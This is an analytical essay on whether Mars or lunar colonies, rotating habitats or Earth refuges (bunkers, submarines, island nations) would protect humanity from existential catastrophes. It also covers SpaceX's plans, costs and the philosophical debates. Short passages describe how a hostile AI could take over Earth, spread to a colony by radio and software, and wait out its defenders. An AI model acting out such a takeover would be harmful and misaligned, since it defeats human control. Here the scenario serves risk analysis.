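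Spare parts take up a growing share of the cargo as equipment ages. In 2014 Sydney Do and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed Mars One, a private plan to send a new crew of four to Mars at each launch opportunity. They estimated that after about 11 years, spare parts would make up 62 percent of the mass arriving from Earth. 3D printers can reproduce the shape of a broken part, but they need a supply of the right metal powder and do poorly at bearings, seals and electronics.

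The best solution is for a colony to make heavy goods itself and stockpile light ones. Suppose each colonist uses 1 kg of chips a year. Fifty years' supply for a million people is 50,000 tonnes, or 500 shiploads, and chips keep well if they stay dry. This stockpile would be a sensible precaution against a long interruption. It would give the colonists 50 years to build chip factories and train people to run them, though they would have to do so without help from Earth.

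No country of a million people makes all its own chips, medicines and machine tools. That doesn't prove that a society of that size couldn't, because small countries trade when it is cheaper than making things themselves. But a Martian city would have to be more self-sufficient than any modern city has tried to be, in a much harsher environment. Highly capable AI and robots could do much of the work and reduce the number of people needed, but the city would have to make chips for them too.

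### Starship and the money

Musk wants Starship, SpaceX's giant reusable rocket, to carry the people and cargo. It first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, although SpaceX cut the flight short for safety after releasing the satellites on board, according to AP's *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026). On the next flight, the upper stage orbited the Earth 14 times, and the launch tower's mechanical arms caught it on its return on 14 November. *SpaceX Catches a Starship* (Smith, 2026) describes this as the first time a spacecraft has returned from orbit and been caught at its launch site. The booster ended up in the Gulf after a low-fuel alarm, so SpaceX has still not recovered both stages from the same flight.

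Full reuse matters because throwing away a rocket after each flight would make a colony unaffordable. But catching Starship's upper stage once doesn't establish that SpaceX can inspect, refurbish and refly it routinely, as IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery* points out. A Starship bound for the Moon or Mars also has to refuel from other Starships in orbit, and SpaceX has not yet shown that it can transfer the very cold propellants there. In May 2026, CP24's *A look at the SpaceX IPO by the numbers* noted that nobody could yet transport even one person to Mars.

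Musk is aiming for 10,000 Starship launches a year by 2030, more than one an hour, according to *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (Wall, 2026). Even that rate would fall short if each ship to Mars needs ten tanker flights (estimates vary widely), because delivering the 100,000 tonnes in the example would then take about 11,000 launches a year, not counting passenger ships. Bringing in a million people over a century, assuming no births, would take another 110 to 220 ships at every launch window. SpaceX also wants to use most of its launches for satellites.

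The freight would be expensive even if Starship succeeds. Donofrio assumed a price of $500 per kilogram to Mars, far below anything available today. At that price, shipping each colonist 100 kg of imports a year would cost $50,000, several times the average income on Earth. The colonists would have to sell something to pay for it, or somebody on Earth would have to subsidise them indefinitely. Donofrio accepts that how a colony could support itself financially is still an open question.

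Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026) reports that SpaceX's board granted Elon Musk, its chief executive, a billion shares in January, and that he will receive the full award only if the company reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Won't Get Paid His New SpaceX Bonus* estimated that the shares could be worth $600 billion or more. The reported condition sets a minimum population but does not require that the colony be able to survive without Earth.

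The company has been more cautious with investors, warning in its draft prospectus that its lunar and interplanetary projects rely on unproven technologies and "may not achieve commercial viability", as Reuters reported in *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*. Companies have to list such risks to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast, but it is closer to the evidence than Musk's timetable.

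That timetable changed in February, when Musk announced that SpaceX had shifted its focus to a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which might take less than ten years, whereas one on Mars would take more than 20. Fox Business' *Musk says SpaceX shifting focus to 'self-growing city' on moon* reports that a year earlier he had called the Moon "a distraction" and planned to send an uncrewed ship to Mars by the end of 2026. He now expects to start on a Mars city in five to seven years, and DW reports that SpaceX plans its first uncrewed voyages to Mars by 2030. *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* (Kovac, 2026) reports that he told investors about the factories in August, after SpaceX had reported a quarterly loss of $542 million from its launch business.

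### *A City on Mars* and its critics

Kelly Weinersmith, a biologist, and Zach Weinersmith, a cartoonist, started researching their 2023 book *A City on Mars* as enthusiasts of space settlement and became sceptics. They argue that people know far too little about reproduction, closed ecosystems and life in partial gravity to settle Mars soon, and that a small settlement would depend on Earth for a very long time. They recommend spending decades on research and then sending a large number of people at once, an approach they call "wait and go big", instead of sending a few pioneers who would have children before anyone knew whether it was safe.

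The Weinersmiths' most original chapters are about law. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids any country to claim territory in space and makes governments responsible for what their companies do there. The treaty is unclear about how far anyone may own what they mine. The Weinersmiths fear that a rush for the few best sites, such as the sunlit ridges and icy craters near the Moon's poles, could lead to conflict between nuclear powers on Earth, in which case a colony meant to protect against catastrophe would have made one more likely.

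Enthusiasts such as Robert Zubrin, founder of the Mars Society, reply that settlers have always set out with questions unanswered, and that waiting for certainty means never going. They regard radiation as a modest extra cancer risk that volunteers may accept, and expect the labour shortage on Mars to push colonists to invent things they could sell to Earth. United States law has let citizens own what they extract in space since 2015, and by June 2025, 55 countries had signed the American-led Artemis Accords on using space resources, according to Porterfield and colleagues. China and Russia lead a separate group.

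The enthusiasts are right that adults may take risks, and that settlers will discover some problems only after they arrive. Their answer is much weaker for children, who cannot volunteer, and for the dependence on Earth, which determination alone doesn't remove. Unlike space colonists, settlers in America found air, soil and animals to hunt. The Weinersmiths may underrate the risk that a catastrophe comes during the decades of waiting they advise, when there would be no colony at all. But a small, early colony would not survive the loss of Earth, so waiting gives up very little protection.

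### The Moon, Mars or a rotating habitat

In the 1970s the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed a third kind of home, a huge habitat in open space that spins to press the people inside against its outer wall. The artificial gravity is ω²r, where ω is the rate of rotation and r the radius. At two turns a minute, which most people could probably get used to, a radius of about 224 metres gives Earth gravity.

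| | Moon | Mars | Rotating habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 17% of Earth's | 38% | Up to 100% |
| Trip from Earth | 2–3 days | 6–9 months | Days, if near the Moon |
| Chances to leave | About every 10 days, by Musk's count | Every 26 months | Frequent, if near the Moon |
| Local materials | Oxygen, metals, polar ice; little carbon or nitrogen | Ice, carbon dioxide, some nitrogen, metals | None |
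| Sunlight | Two-week nights in most places | Nearly 25-hour day, weaker light | Almost constant |

Mars is the best of the three for self-sufficiency because it has everything that plants need. Lunar colonists would have to import carbon and nitrogen or recycle them with very small losses. The Moon is a much better place to learn, though, because replacements for broken machines can arrive from Earth within days. Such quick resupply would also let a lunar city grow for decades without ever becoming independent.

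A rotating habitat can provide full gravity, though it is the hardest of the three options to supply. A design in a 1975 NASA study, for 10,000 people, had a radiation shield of nearly 10 million tonnes, about 1,000 tonnes per person, all of it from the Moon. Building it would therefore require a large lunar industry first. But if mammals need nearly full gravity to reproduce, a rotating habitat may be the only one of the three where a population could last.

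### When a colony could be independent

People who give dates are often talking about different achievements:

| Who | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | A "self-growing city" on the Moon | Before about 2036 |
| Musk | A city on Mars | After about 2046 |
| Cannon and Britt | A million people on Mars growing all their own food | About a century after settlement begins |
| The Weinersmiths | Settlement after long research | No date, but much later than enthusiasts say |

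Most experts think a million people on Mars is at least decades away, according to Dawn's *SpaceX to give out bonus when 1m humans settle on Mars* (2026). Musk's dates are probably far too early. In 2017 he aimed to land cargo on Mars in 2022 and people in 2024, and neither has happened. If the first settlers arrive in the mid-2030s, the century in Cannon and Britt's model would end in the 2130s, and that model covers only food. Learning to make chips, medicines and machines there would probably take at least as long, so independence before 2100 looks unlikely.

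AI could make a colony self-sufficient sooner by designing its factories and running the robots that build them. But AI that capable could also carry out the takeover that many people want a colony to guard against, and it would exist before the colony was finished. Anyone worried about the next 30 years should assume that no colony will be able to survive without Earth in that time.

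## Which catastrophes a colony would outlive

Even a self-sustaining colony, with its own chip factories, medicines and children, would protect humanity only against disasters that don't reach it. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, sets out the basic argument that a catastrophe has to strike every group of people to end humanity, and that a disaster on Earth need not spread to a colony.

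In *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, published by Practical Ethics, Anders Sandberg argues that Mars would be well isolated because the long voyage would act as a quarantine, the delay in communication would limit the spread of dangerous information, and an attacker would need interplanetary weapons. He thinks a second world would at least halve the danger from disasters confined to one planet.

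A colony does nothing about the disasters that strike both planets. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 6. The table sets his estimates for particular threats beside the protection that a colony on Mars might offer:

| Threat | Ord's estimate | How it could reach Mars | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
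| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 | It couldn't | Nearly complete |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | Infected passengers | Very good |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Purpose-built rockets | Good if the colony is neutral |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | Passengers, saboteurs, a sequence sent by radio | Good against accidents, poor against a determined attacker |
| Self-replicating machines | None given | Contaminated cargo | Depends on the design |
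| Hostile AI | 1 in 10 | Radio, software, robots, ships | Very little |
| Worldwide tyranny | None given | Soldiers, threats | Uncertain |

Ord's figures are rough personal judgements, but if they are even approximately right, a colony protects best against the least likely threats. A colony that removed every risk except AI would still leave about 10 of the 17 percentage points of risk.

### Asteroids and nuclear war

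The asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs would not have harmed a colony on Mars. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (Ćirković 2019) gives the traditional estimate that the chance of an asteroid causing human extinction is about 1 in 100 million per year, so even complete protection would remove very little risk. The philosopher Ian Stoner doubts that such an impact would kill every human. In a passage quoted in Gottlieb's *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, he says the dinosaurs died "because they lacked blankets". Stoner adds that a colony on Mars would not help against a nearby supernova, which would hit both planets.

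A Mars colony could survive a nuclear war on Earth, because soot from burning cities would stay in Earth's atmosphere and today's nuclear missiles cannot reach Mars. Stoner objects that people carry war with them wherever they go. Gottlieb answers that a nuclear war on Earth need not spread to Mars, which is right as long as the colony stays out of it. But a rocket that can deliver settlers can also deliver a warhead, and a pressurised city is easy to wreck. The colonists would have months of warning while the warhead travelled, but nowhere to go. A colony allied with one side would therefore be much less safe than a neutral one.

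A habitat near Earth would be worse off. *Ark I*, the Lifeboat Foundation design by Dickey, Doehring and Globus, would start the colony in orbit 400 kilometres up and move it further away later. The United States, Russia, China and India have all destroyed satellites in tests, some below that altitude and some above it. A war that began before the colony moved could destroy it within hours.

Slate Star Codex's *[ACC] Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* (2019) describes extreme isolation as a colony's advantage over shelters on Earth, which might also keep a small group alive through a pandemic or a nuclear winter.

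### Pandemics

A Mars colony is well placed to escape a natural epidemic. Ships can leave Earth for Mars only every 26 months. If a new virus appeared at a random time, the next ship would leave 13 months later on average and take six to nine months to arrive. Most respiratory infections would cause symptoms long before landing, and the colonists could then isolate the passengers. If they couldn't, they might have to turn the ship away, although it might not have enough fuel to return. The Moon is only two or three days away, so a colony there would have to build and enforce its own quarantine.

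A disease that stays hidden for years, as HIV can, would defeat this protection. Someone who wanted to kill the colonists could also recruit one of them, or send an accomplice the genetic sequence of a virus. The communication delay in Sandberg's argument offers little protection against this, because a radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, too long for conversation, but a file would still arrive intact. A colony that made its own medicines would probably have the equipment to make viruses as well. A virus could then spread through the recycled air in connected buildings, and losing a few specialists might stop the machines that kept everyone else alive.

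### Self-replicating machines

According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Supplemental FAQ*, grey goo could not escape Earth's gravity by itself, but a traveller might carry some aboard a ship, or a meteor strike might blast some into space. The foundation therefore wants passengers strictly searched and colonies placed as far from Earth as possible.

Fast replicators would be easier to keep out of a colony than dormant ones. With Freitas's growth time of 100 seconds, they would consume their ship long before it arrived. A dormant replicator hidden in cargo is more dangerous, and the damage it could do on Mars would depend on what it fed on. If it fed on living matter, it could consume only the farms and the colonists, which the colonists could perhaps defend. But Freitas's grey dust would need only carbon dioxide and sunlight, and the Martian atmosphere is about 95 percent carbon dioxide. An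 attacker could therefore choose a design that would grow there without touching the colony's farms.

### Hostile AI, and what Hassabis told Musk

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, reportedly told Elon Musk that AI would follow people to Mars. People often quote this remark to dismiss Mars as a refuge from AI. Three published accounts of the conversation, which took place at SpaceX's factory, differ from one another.

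The earliest account of the exchange between Musk and Hassabis seems to be Maureen Dowd's 2017 article in *Vanity Fair*, excerpted in Financial Advisor. In Dowd's version, Musk said that humanity needed Mars as a "bolt-hole" in case AI turned against it, and Hassabis, amused, replied that AI would simply follow. In the *New York Times*'s 2023 version, quoted by Gizmodo, Musk spoke of escaping overpopulation and other dangers. Hassabis answered that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow and destroy humanity on Mars too, a possibility Musk had not considered.

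Isaacson's *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023) quotes Hassabis about the visit but omits the remark about following. In this account, Musk listed world war, an asteroid strike and the collapse of civilisation, and Hassabis told him to add AI. Musk was silent for almost a minute, and soon invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

Two of the three accounts therefore support the substance of the remark, but neither quotes it directly. They also differ on whether Musk already feared AI. The familiar line is best treated as a journalist's paraphrase.

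The point attributed to Hassabis is correct. An AI could reach Mars by radio within minutes and spread through the software that ran the colony's air plant and robots. The colonists could cut the link and refuse every ship, but they would have to do so before the AI revealed its intentions, when they had no obvious reason to. An AI that had already taken over Earth would control the industry of a whole planet and could wait for the next launch opportunity. Gottlieb reports that Ord also thinks unaligned AI would probably affect every colony if it affected Earth. Sandberg accepts that a malevolent AI is unlikely to leave one world alone. Spreading out would give people more time to respond, as he adds, but the time would help only colonists who had some means of defeating the AI.

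Distance would help more if the AI didn't survive the disaster it caused, or if someone had used it to design a virus. In the second case, the colony would face an ordinary pandemic and have the advantage of a long quarantine. Musk told Isaacson in 2023 that, with AI coming, getting to Mars was "now far more pressing". But an AI takeover is one of the worst reasons to hurry, because distance protects against it less than against any other danger.

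### Worldwide tyranny

A free colony could preserve humanity's prospects even if a permanent dictatorship ruled Earth. Whether the dictatorship could also rule the colony depends on how quickly it could send orders and soldiers. Kevin Kohler, whose analysis Gottlieb uses, studied the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires. He concluded that a government can function if messages take up to about three months each way and an army up to about six months to arrive.

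Messages reach Mars in minutes, so Gottlieb places the planet well within the reach of a dictator on Earth. Military control is less certain, since the trip can exceed Kohler's limit and reinforcements might have to wait two years. A self-sustaining colony could also survive a blockade. But a dictator might be able to control it without occupying it, by credibly threatening to destroy its life support. The colony could also become a tyranny on its own, since whoever controlled the air supply would have enormous power over everyone else.

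### Six million times the security

The Lifeboat Foundation argues that a small colony would be far easier to protect from its own inhabitants. It states that, because of Earth's larger population, Earth would need security six million times as strict to have the same chance of survival. It doesn't show the calculation, but the number matches a ratio of populations. Earth had about six billion people at the time, and Dickey and colleagues planned for 1,000 permanent residents on Ark I:

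6,000,000,000 / 1,000 = 6,000,000

Peter Curreri, a NASA scientist, illustrates the ratio in *Optimized O'Neill/Glaser Model for Human Population of Space* by imagining that everyone has a red button that kills all the people in their habitat. He uses the rate of murder-suicide, about 2.5 per million people a year, as a rough guide to how many would press it. At that rate, 15,000 people a year would press it on Earth, compared with one every 400 years in a colony of 1,000. For Earth to be as safe as the colony, its police would have to stop all but one in six million attackers.

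The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that destroying Earth is as easy as destroying a colony. A better version counts only the people who have the means:

ratio = (Earth's population × share able to destroy Earth) / (colony's population × share able to destroy the colony)

Suppose that one person in a million on Earth could kill everyone, and that one colonist in ten could kill the colony by sabotaging its air or power (both shares are invented). That gives 6,000 dangerous people on Earth and 100 in the colony, so Earth would need security 60 times as strict, rather than the six million times suggested by comparing total populations. If only 100 people on Earth had the means, the colony would have no advantage, and if fewer did, the colony would need stricter security than Earth.

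The ratio also shrinks as the colony grows. A colony of a million people, which might be large enough to support its own industry, would have a ratio of 6,000 even on the foundation's assumptions. If every resident had Curreri's red button, the colony would have only about an 8 percent chance of lasting a year. The foundation's argument is therefore strongest for tiny colonies, which are less likely to be self-sufficient.

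The foundation argues that small spaces are easier to secure, noting that Israel can protect an aeroplane but can't stop every attack on the ground. However small the space, though, an attacker may already be inside it. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The captain couldn't get back in because airlines had strengthened cockpit doors to keep attackers out.

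The foundation adds that if one colony failed, the others could learn from its mistake. That applies to a fire or a leak, but not to a replicator or a hostile AI that spread to the other colonies from the one where someone made it. If each of 1,000 colonies had an independent 0.1 percent chance per century of releasing something that could reach all the others, there would be about a 63 percent chance per century that at least one did. Each new colony would be another place where people could do dangerous work, probably beyond the reach of Earth's inspectors.

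Curreri's model supports having several habitats, as long as a disaster in one cannot harm the rest, but it overstates the benefit. With three attackers and three habitats, his formula gives a 10 percent chance that every habitat has an attacker. If each attacker is equally likely to live in any of the three, 6 of the 27 possible arrangements put one attacker in each habitat, so the correct figure is about 22 percent.

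### Asteroids as weapons

According to *Security Among The Stars* (2022), an essay for the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, space settlement could make extinction less likely, "but only if we do it right". By contrast, the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that it is extremely imprudent to treat space colonisation as a hedge against extinction. According to Gottlieb's summary of the book, Deudney fears that expansion would lead to more violent wars, worsen natural threats, loosen the restraints on dangerous technologies and help tyrants. It could also split humanity into groups alien to one another and bring dangers that nobody has yet imagined.

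His best example is asteroid deflection, because anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth might also be able to push one towards it. Nobody can move a very large asteroid yet. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft changed the orbit of a body about 160 metres across. An asteroid 10 kilometres across, like the one that killed the dinosaurs, would have roughly 240,000 times the mass. A space industry large enough to support colonies could gradually develop the ability to move asteroids of that size.

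Gottlieb replies, correctly, that bases around the Solar System would let defenders reach more asteroids and reach them sooner. But the danger from asteroids is already so small that there is little left to remove. The technology would be more dangerous than the asteroids it was meant to stop if its misuse had more than a 1 in 100 million chance of causing extinction each year.

An asteroid would still be an impractical weapon. Steering one could take years, and defenders might notice and push it back. An attacker living on Earth would also die. People in a self-sustaining colony would lack that deterrent, because they could destroy Earth and survive. Deudney's argument therefore applies most strongly to self-sustaining colonies, the kind that would be useful as insurance. Gottlieb concedes that this may be a real problem.

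Deudney is less convincing when he warns that colonists would drop the restraints on superintelligent AI. Gottlieb points out that colonists would know distance could not protect them from such an AI, and that it will probably exist before the colonies do. He also suggests that remote laboratories could make some dangerous research safer. This might work for viruses if the researchers never sent anything infectious home.

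### Torres and Ćirković on war between the stars

The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that the danger would grow as people spread further. Settlers would evolve into many species with different bodies, beliefs and values. They would have terrible weapons and live too far apart for a single government to keep the peace. Torres compares their situation to the one described by the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in which people without a common ruler live in constant fear of one another.

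Ćirković makes several replies:

- Aggression is a product of natural selection. Beings who had left biological evolution behind, such as minds running on computers, would probably lose much of it.
- An army would need years to cross between stars, while defenders could prepare, concentrate their forces and destroy whatever the attackers had come to take. Raiders could find billions of undefended stars instead.
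- Torres imagines weapons that could destroy a galaxy. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take the energy from converting more than 3,000 suns entirely into energy, with no known way to release it.
- People will become more diverse on Earth too. Preventing this would require the kind of repression that has caused many of history's worst crimes.

His point about evolution doesn't address part of Torres's argument. In Hobbes's account, peaceful people may attack first because they fear that someone else will. A society without natural aggression could still reason this way if it couldn't observe its neighbours or trust their promises.

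The argument about defence is better, but it mainly rules out wars for plunder. An attacker who wanted to destroy a rival would not care if the rival wrecked its own resources. The defenders' safety would depend on the future offence–defence balance, which nobody knows.

Ćirković's most persuasive objection is that Torres treats a town on Mars like an empire spread across the galaxy. People on Mars could exchange messages with Earth within the hour, and they would not become a separate species for a very long time. Ćirković is wrong to compare delays of years or decades to those of ancient empires, since Kohler's limit is about three months, but that limit strengthens the distinction between Mars and the stars. Torres's premises may be enough to argue against settling other stars, but they have little bearing on whether to build a first colony. Deudney's fear of rivalry within the Solar System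 is more relevant to that decision.

Ćirković also argues that if humans never settled space, another intelligent species could take over the galaxy and might treat humans badly. This argument depends on aliens that nobody has detected, so it gives a funder no reason to prefer a colony this century. He argues more simply, and more convincingly, that Earth has only one biosphere and that a single system is more fragile than several.

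### Suffering, and children who did not choose Mars

If humanity spread across many worlds, there would be more suffering because there would be more people. Gottlieb doesn't count that alone as an objection. He asks how much happiness would make up for the suffering, using a test by the researcher David Althaus. The test asks people to consider creating a world where 100 people suffer extremely and x people live in a utopia, and to give the smallest x they would accept. Someone who answers 10,000 requires 100 very happy lives for each terrible one. If that person expected the settled worlds to have fewer happy lives than that for each terrible one, they should oppose settling them, even if settlement made extinction less likely.

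The philosopher Marko Kovic imagines a future in which ten billion people live on Earth much as they do today. In this future, another two billion live on Venus with chronic lung disease after a failed attempt to make the planet habitable, and half a million live on Mars with damaged muscles, bones and DNA. Gottlieb replies that most moral theories would still count this as better than an Earth with no colonies, if the settlers' lives were worth living. That may be true of total well-being, but it doesn't settle whether planners may knowingly give particular children such lives.

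The designers of Ark I expect that children raised on the Moon or Mars would find visiting Earth too painful and exhausting. Nobody has tested this. If the designers are right, people born in a colony could never move to Earth, even to escape a bad government. Gottlieb acknowledges that life in a colony could encourage authoritarian rule and restrict reproductive rights, but argues that people shouldn't expect the same freedoms in space as on Earth. He cites a dilemma described by the philosopher Tony Milligan, in which a colony with too little freedom may not be worth founding, but one with too much may not survive.

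This is a good defence of strict rules about airlocks but a poor defence of pressure on women to have children, which a colony might apply if too few births threatened its survival. If planners waited for the research that the Weinersmiths recommend, other children could have better lives, even if, as some philosophers would say, the colony's children aren't wronged because they would otherwise never have existed.

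### An untouched Mars

Stoner's main objection concerns Mars itself, where a permanent colony would break two rules. Under his Principle of Scientific Conservation, scientists may damage an object of scientific interest only if this doesn't threaten what makes the object valuable and they have no adequate alternative. The second rule is that visitors to a wilderness should leave it, after a suitable time, as if they had never come.

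Gottlieb accepts for the sake of argument that people have a duty to conserve Mars, but thinks that human survival outweighs it. He imagines a newly discovered pyramid containing the best hope of a cure for cancer, which scientists can reach only by destroying the pyramid. He argues that most people would allow the destruction even if the chance of success were only 30 percent. He regards 30 percent as a conservative estimate of a Mars colony's chance of success. He concludes that the colony is permissible too, since saving humanity is more important than curing cancer.

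The comparison overstates the colony's expected benefit. Cancer kills people every day, so a cure would certainly be useful, but a successful colony would save humanity only if a disaster killed everyone on Earth and spared Mars. If the chance of such a disaster were 1 percent, a 30 percent chance of building the colony in time would give a 0.3 percent chance of saving humanity. That could still outweigh the loss to science, because so much is at stake, but Gottlieb's pyramid doesn't show that it would.

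Gottlieb adds that a colony on Mars might be justified as a stepping stone to safer places, even if Mars were a poor refuge. This makes the benefit less certain, since the later colonies would also have to succeed. He also notes that a large space station would avoid Stoner's objection, though he expects it to need continual supplies from Earth.

Stoner and Gottlieb disagree more about whether anyone should ever settle Mars than about the next few decades. Gottlieb accepts in his 2023 chapter that if scientists found microbes there, delaying settlement to study them might be wise unless a disaster were close. The search for life should also come before settlement, because microbes that settlers brought from Earth could make it much harder to tell whether Mars ever had life of its own.

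## Comparing colonies with refuges on Earth and with prevention

People could build a refuge on Earth decades before anyone could live on Mars without supplies from Earth. A refuge is a place stocked and isolated so that a group can survive a global catastrophe and rebuild. Its builders start with breathable air and normal gravity, and engineers can reach it when something breaks. It serves the same purpose as a colony, so a funder should compare the two with each other and with preventing the catastrophe.

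### When a refuge would make a difference

Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, describes a refuge as a bet that a catastrophe happens, that the people inside survive it, and that they can then help civilisation recover when nobody outside could. He sorted the proposed catastrophes by whether they leave room for that:

| Kind of catastrophe | Examples | What a refuge adds |
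|---|---|---|
| Too destructive | Hostile AI, grey goo | Nothing, because the occupants die too |
| Not destructive enough | Earthquakes, hurricanes | Nothing, because plenty of other people survive |
| Very long environmental damage | Climate change, a nearby supernova | Little, because the damage outlasts the refuge |
| Rapid killing of everyone outside | Engineered pandemic, cobalt bombs | Possibly the only survivors |
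| Worldwide famine | Nuclear winter, huge eruptions | A food store that nobody else can reach |
| Social collapse | Extreme pandemic or war | People, skills and supplies in one place |

A cobalt bomb is a nuclear weapon with a casing that turns into long-lasting radioactive dust. According to public records, nobody has built one, and Beckstead doubts that the dust would spread evenly enough to kill everyone.

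Even in the promising cases, other people may survive without a refuge. Beckstead lists submarine crews, farmers, survivalists and more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples as possible survivors. In a famine, an armed group that seized a grain store might do as well as people in a refuge. Beckstead thinks a refuge is most useful if it keeps a coordinated group together while other survivors are scattered. The economist Robin Hanson would include hunters and subsistence farmers in a refuge, since 100 people can't run an industrial society.

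Beckstead guessed, without arguing the case in detail, that ordinary work on biosecurity and nuclear security, or on producing food quickly in a crisis, would do more than refuges. Turchin and Green replied in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017) that he had underestimated pandemics and radioactive contamination, which new technology could make much more likely. They are probably right about pandemics, because an attacker could release several agents at once and deliberately infect remote places.

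Turchin and Green accept that refuges help in only a narrow range of disasters. Asteroids 10 kilometres across are about 30 times rarer than those 1 kilometre across, and those 100 kilometres across are about 30 times rarer again. If a refuge is decisive only for the 10-kilometre size, it matters in about 3 percent of these impacts. About 97 percent are too small to make a refuge necessary, and 0.1 percent are too large for one to help. Other dangers need not follow the same pattern, and an attacker who wants to kill everyone will aim for the most destructive disasters.

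### Bunkers and sealed shelters

Switzerland has shelter places for its whole population, and Beckstead reports that they hold about four and a half months of food. In 2024 the Swiss government proposed charging home builders 1,400 francs for each shelter place they don't build, which gives a rough idea of the price of basic protection. In June 2025 Ralph Tiesler, the head of Germany's civil protection agency, called for shelter space for a million people, mostly in existing tunnels, stations and basements. These shelters would protect people from bombs and fallout, but occupants would have to leave long before a nuclear winter ended.

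Storing more food is cheap. Turchin and Green note that 600 grams of dry rice provides about 2,100 kilocalories, roughly enough for a day. A thousand people would eat about 1,100 tonnes in five years, which would cost around $550,000 at $500 a tonne. These people would also need protein, fat and vitamins. The expensive parts of a refuge are the building, the power supply and a staff willing to live there.

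A shelter against airborne germs needs a fan that pushes filtered air inside. This keeps the pressure slightly higher than outdoors, so air leaks out through any cracks instead of in. A high-efficiency (HEPA) filter lets through at most 3 in 10,000 of the particles hardest to catch. Two in a row would let through about 9 in 100 million if the second worked as well as the first. Engineers can test such a shelter with harmless particles before it is needed, which is possible for few other protections against extinction.

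The greater danger is that someone carries the disease inside. If a share q of the population is infected without knowing it, and n people chosen at random enter, the chance that none of them is infected is

(1 − q)^n

If 100 people enter a refuge, the chance that none of them is infected is 90 percent when one person in 1,000 in the population is infected, but only 37 percent when one in 100 is. The best protection is to keep a crew living in the refuge all the time and quarantine replacements for a long period before they join.

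In *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) say that a good refuge should, among other things, be continuously occupied, secret and self-sufficient, and hold enough people to repopulate the world. Their "gold standard" is complete isolation from the Earth's surface, whether underground, underwater or in space. Occupants of an underground refuge would have trouble getting rid of heat, because rock warms by about 25 °C per kilometre of depth and the power plant adds more heat. Baum and colleagues suggest piping the heat away, or building near flowing groundwater or in ice.

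### Submarines

A submarine sits in cold water, so it has no such difficulty, and its crew can make oxygen and fresh water from the sea. Turchin and Green work through the example of an American Ohio-class submarine, which carries 155 people and 24 missiles of 59 tonnes each. Replacing the missiles with supplies would free 1,416 tonnes. If each person uses 5 kilograms a day, the supplies last

1,416,000 / (155 × 5) ≈ 1,827 days

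or five years. That is also about the longest that Turchin and Green think a submarine could go without an overhaul in port. The longest known stay underwater is only about three months. They give these rough costs:

| Refuge | People | Time without support | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing submarines with mixed crews, seeds and tools | about 1,000 | 4 months | $1–100 million |
| One retired submarine, converted | 100–300 | 6 months | about $1 billion |
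| One new submarine, built as a refuge | 200–500 | 2 years or more | $2 billion |
| A fleet of about ten | 2,000–5,000 | 2 years or more | $100 billion |

Some of these prices look unreliable. The $2 billion estimate for a specially designed refuge seems low, since Turchin and Green put the newest American missile submarines at $6 billion each. The fleet costs five times as much as ten of those refuges. Adding seeds, tools and more women to crews that navies already pay for is the best value, even though it offers the least protection.

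Turchin and Green guess that a submarine refuge would have a 1 to 10 percent chance of ensuring human survival, depending on the catastrophe.

### Islands

An island country already has farms, hospitals and universities, so it could preserve much more of civilisation than a bunker. *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) compared 20 island states, each with more than 250,000 people and no land border. Australia ranked first, followed closely by New Zealand and then Iceland. *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* later scored them 0.71, 0.64 and 0.58 out of 1 on an index based on 14 measures.

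Covid-19 partly tested the idea of refuges on Earth. Western Australia kept the disease rare for most of two years by controlling its borders, even with the rest of Australia. That success depended on knowing about the disease before it had spread widely there. A pathogen that spread for ten weeks without causing symptoms could arrive before anyone thought of closing the border.

Closing a border is expensive, but *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats* found that it could be worthwhile in a very severe pandemic. The result depends mainly on how many deaths the country expects to avoid. If the border has to stay closed for a long time, or if trade suffers, the pandemic has to be worse to justify the closure.

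The review *No Place to Hide?* warns that even Australia and New Zealand would struggle without imported medicine, fuel and fertiliser. It also notes that a small group of researchers wrote many of the papers favouring these two countries, so other places may be better than the rankings suggest. Stocks of essential imports and a rehearsed plan for closing the border would cost far less than a new city and would also help in lesser emergencies.

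### The claim that nowhere on Earth is safe

The Lifeboat Foundation rejects islands as refuges because it expects future disasters to leave "no place of sanctuary on Earth's surface". It dismisses a deep-sea colony because of the pressure and because grey goo could reach it. Yet it also supports self-contained bunkers on Earth, which would make little sense if every refuge there were bound to fail.

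The claim is plausible for an AI takeover and for machines that consume the biosphere, but a colony would be little help against an AI takeover, and nobody knows how to build such machines. The claim is much weaker for other dangers. *No Place to Hide?* found no country that could withstand every disaster it covered, but humanity can survive without such a place as long as some people somewhere live through whichever disaster happens.

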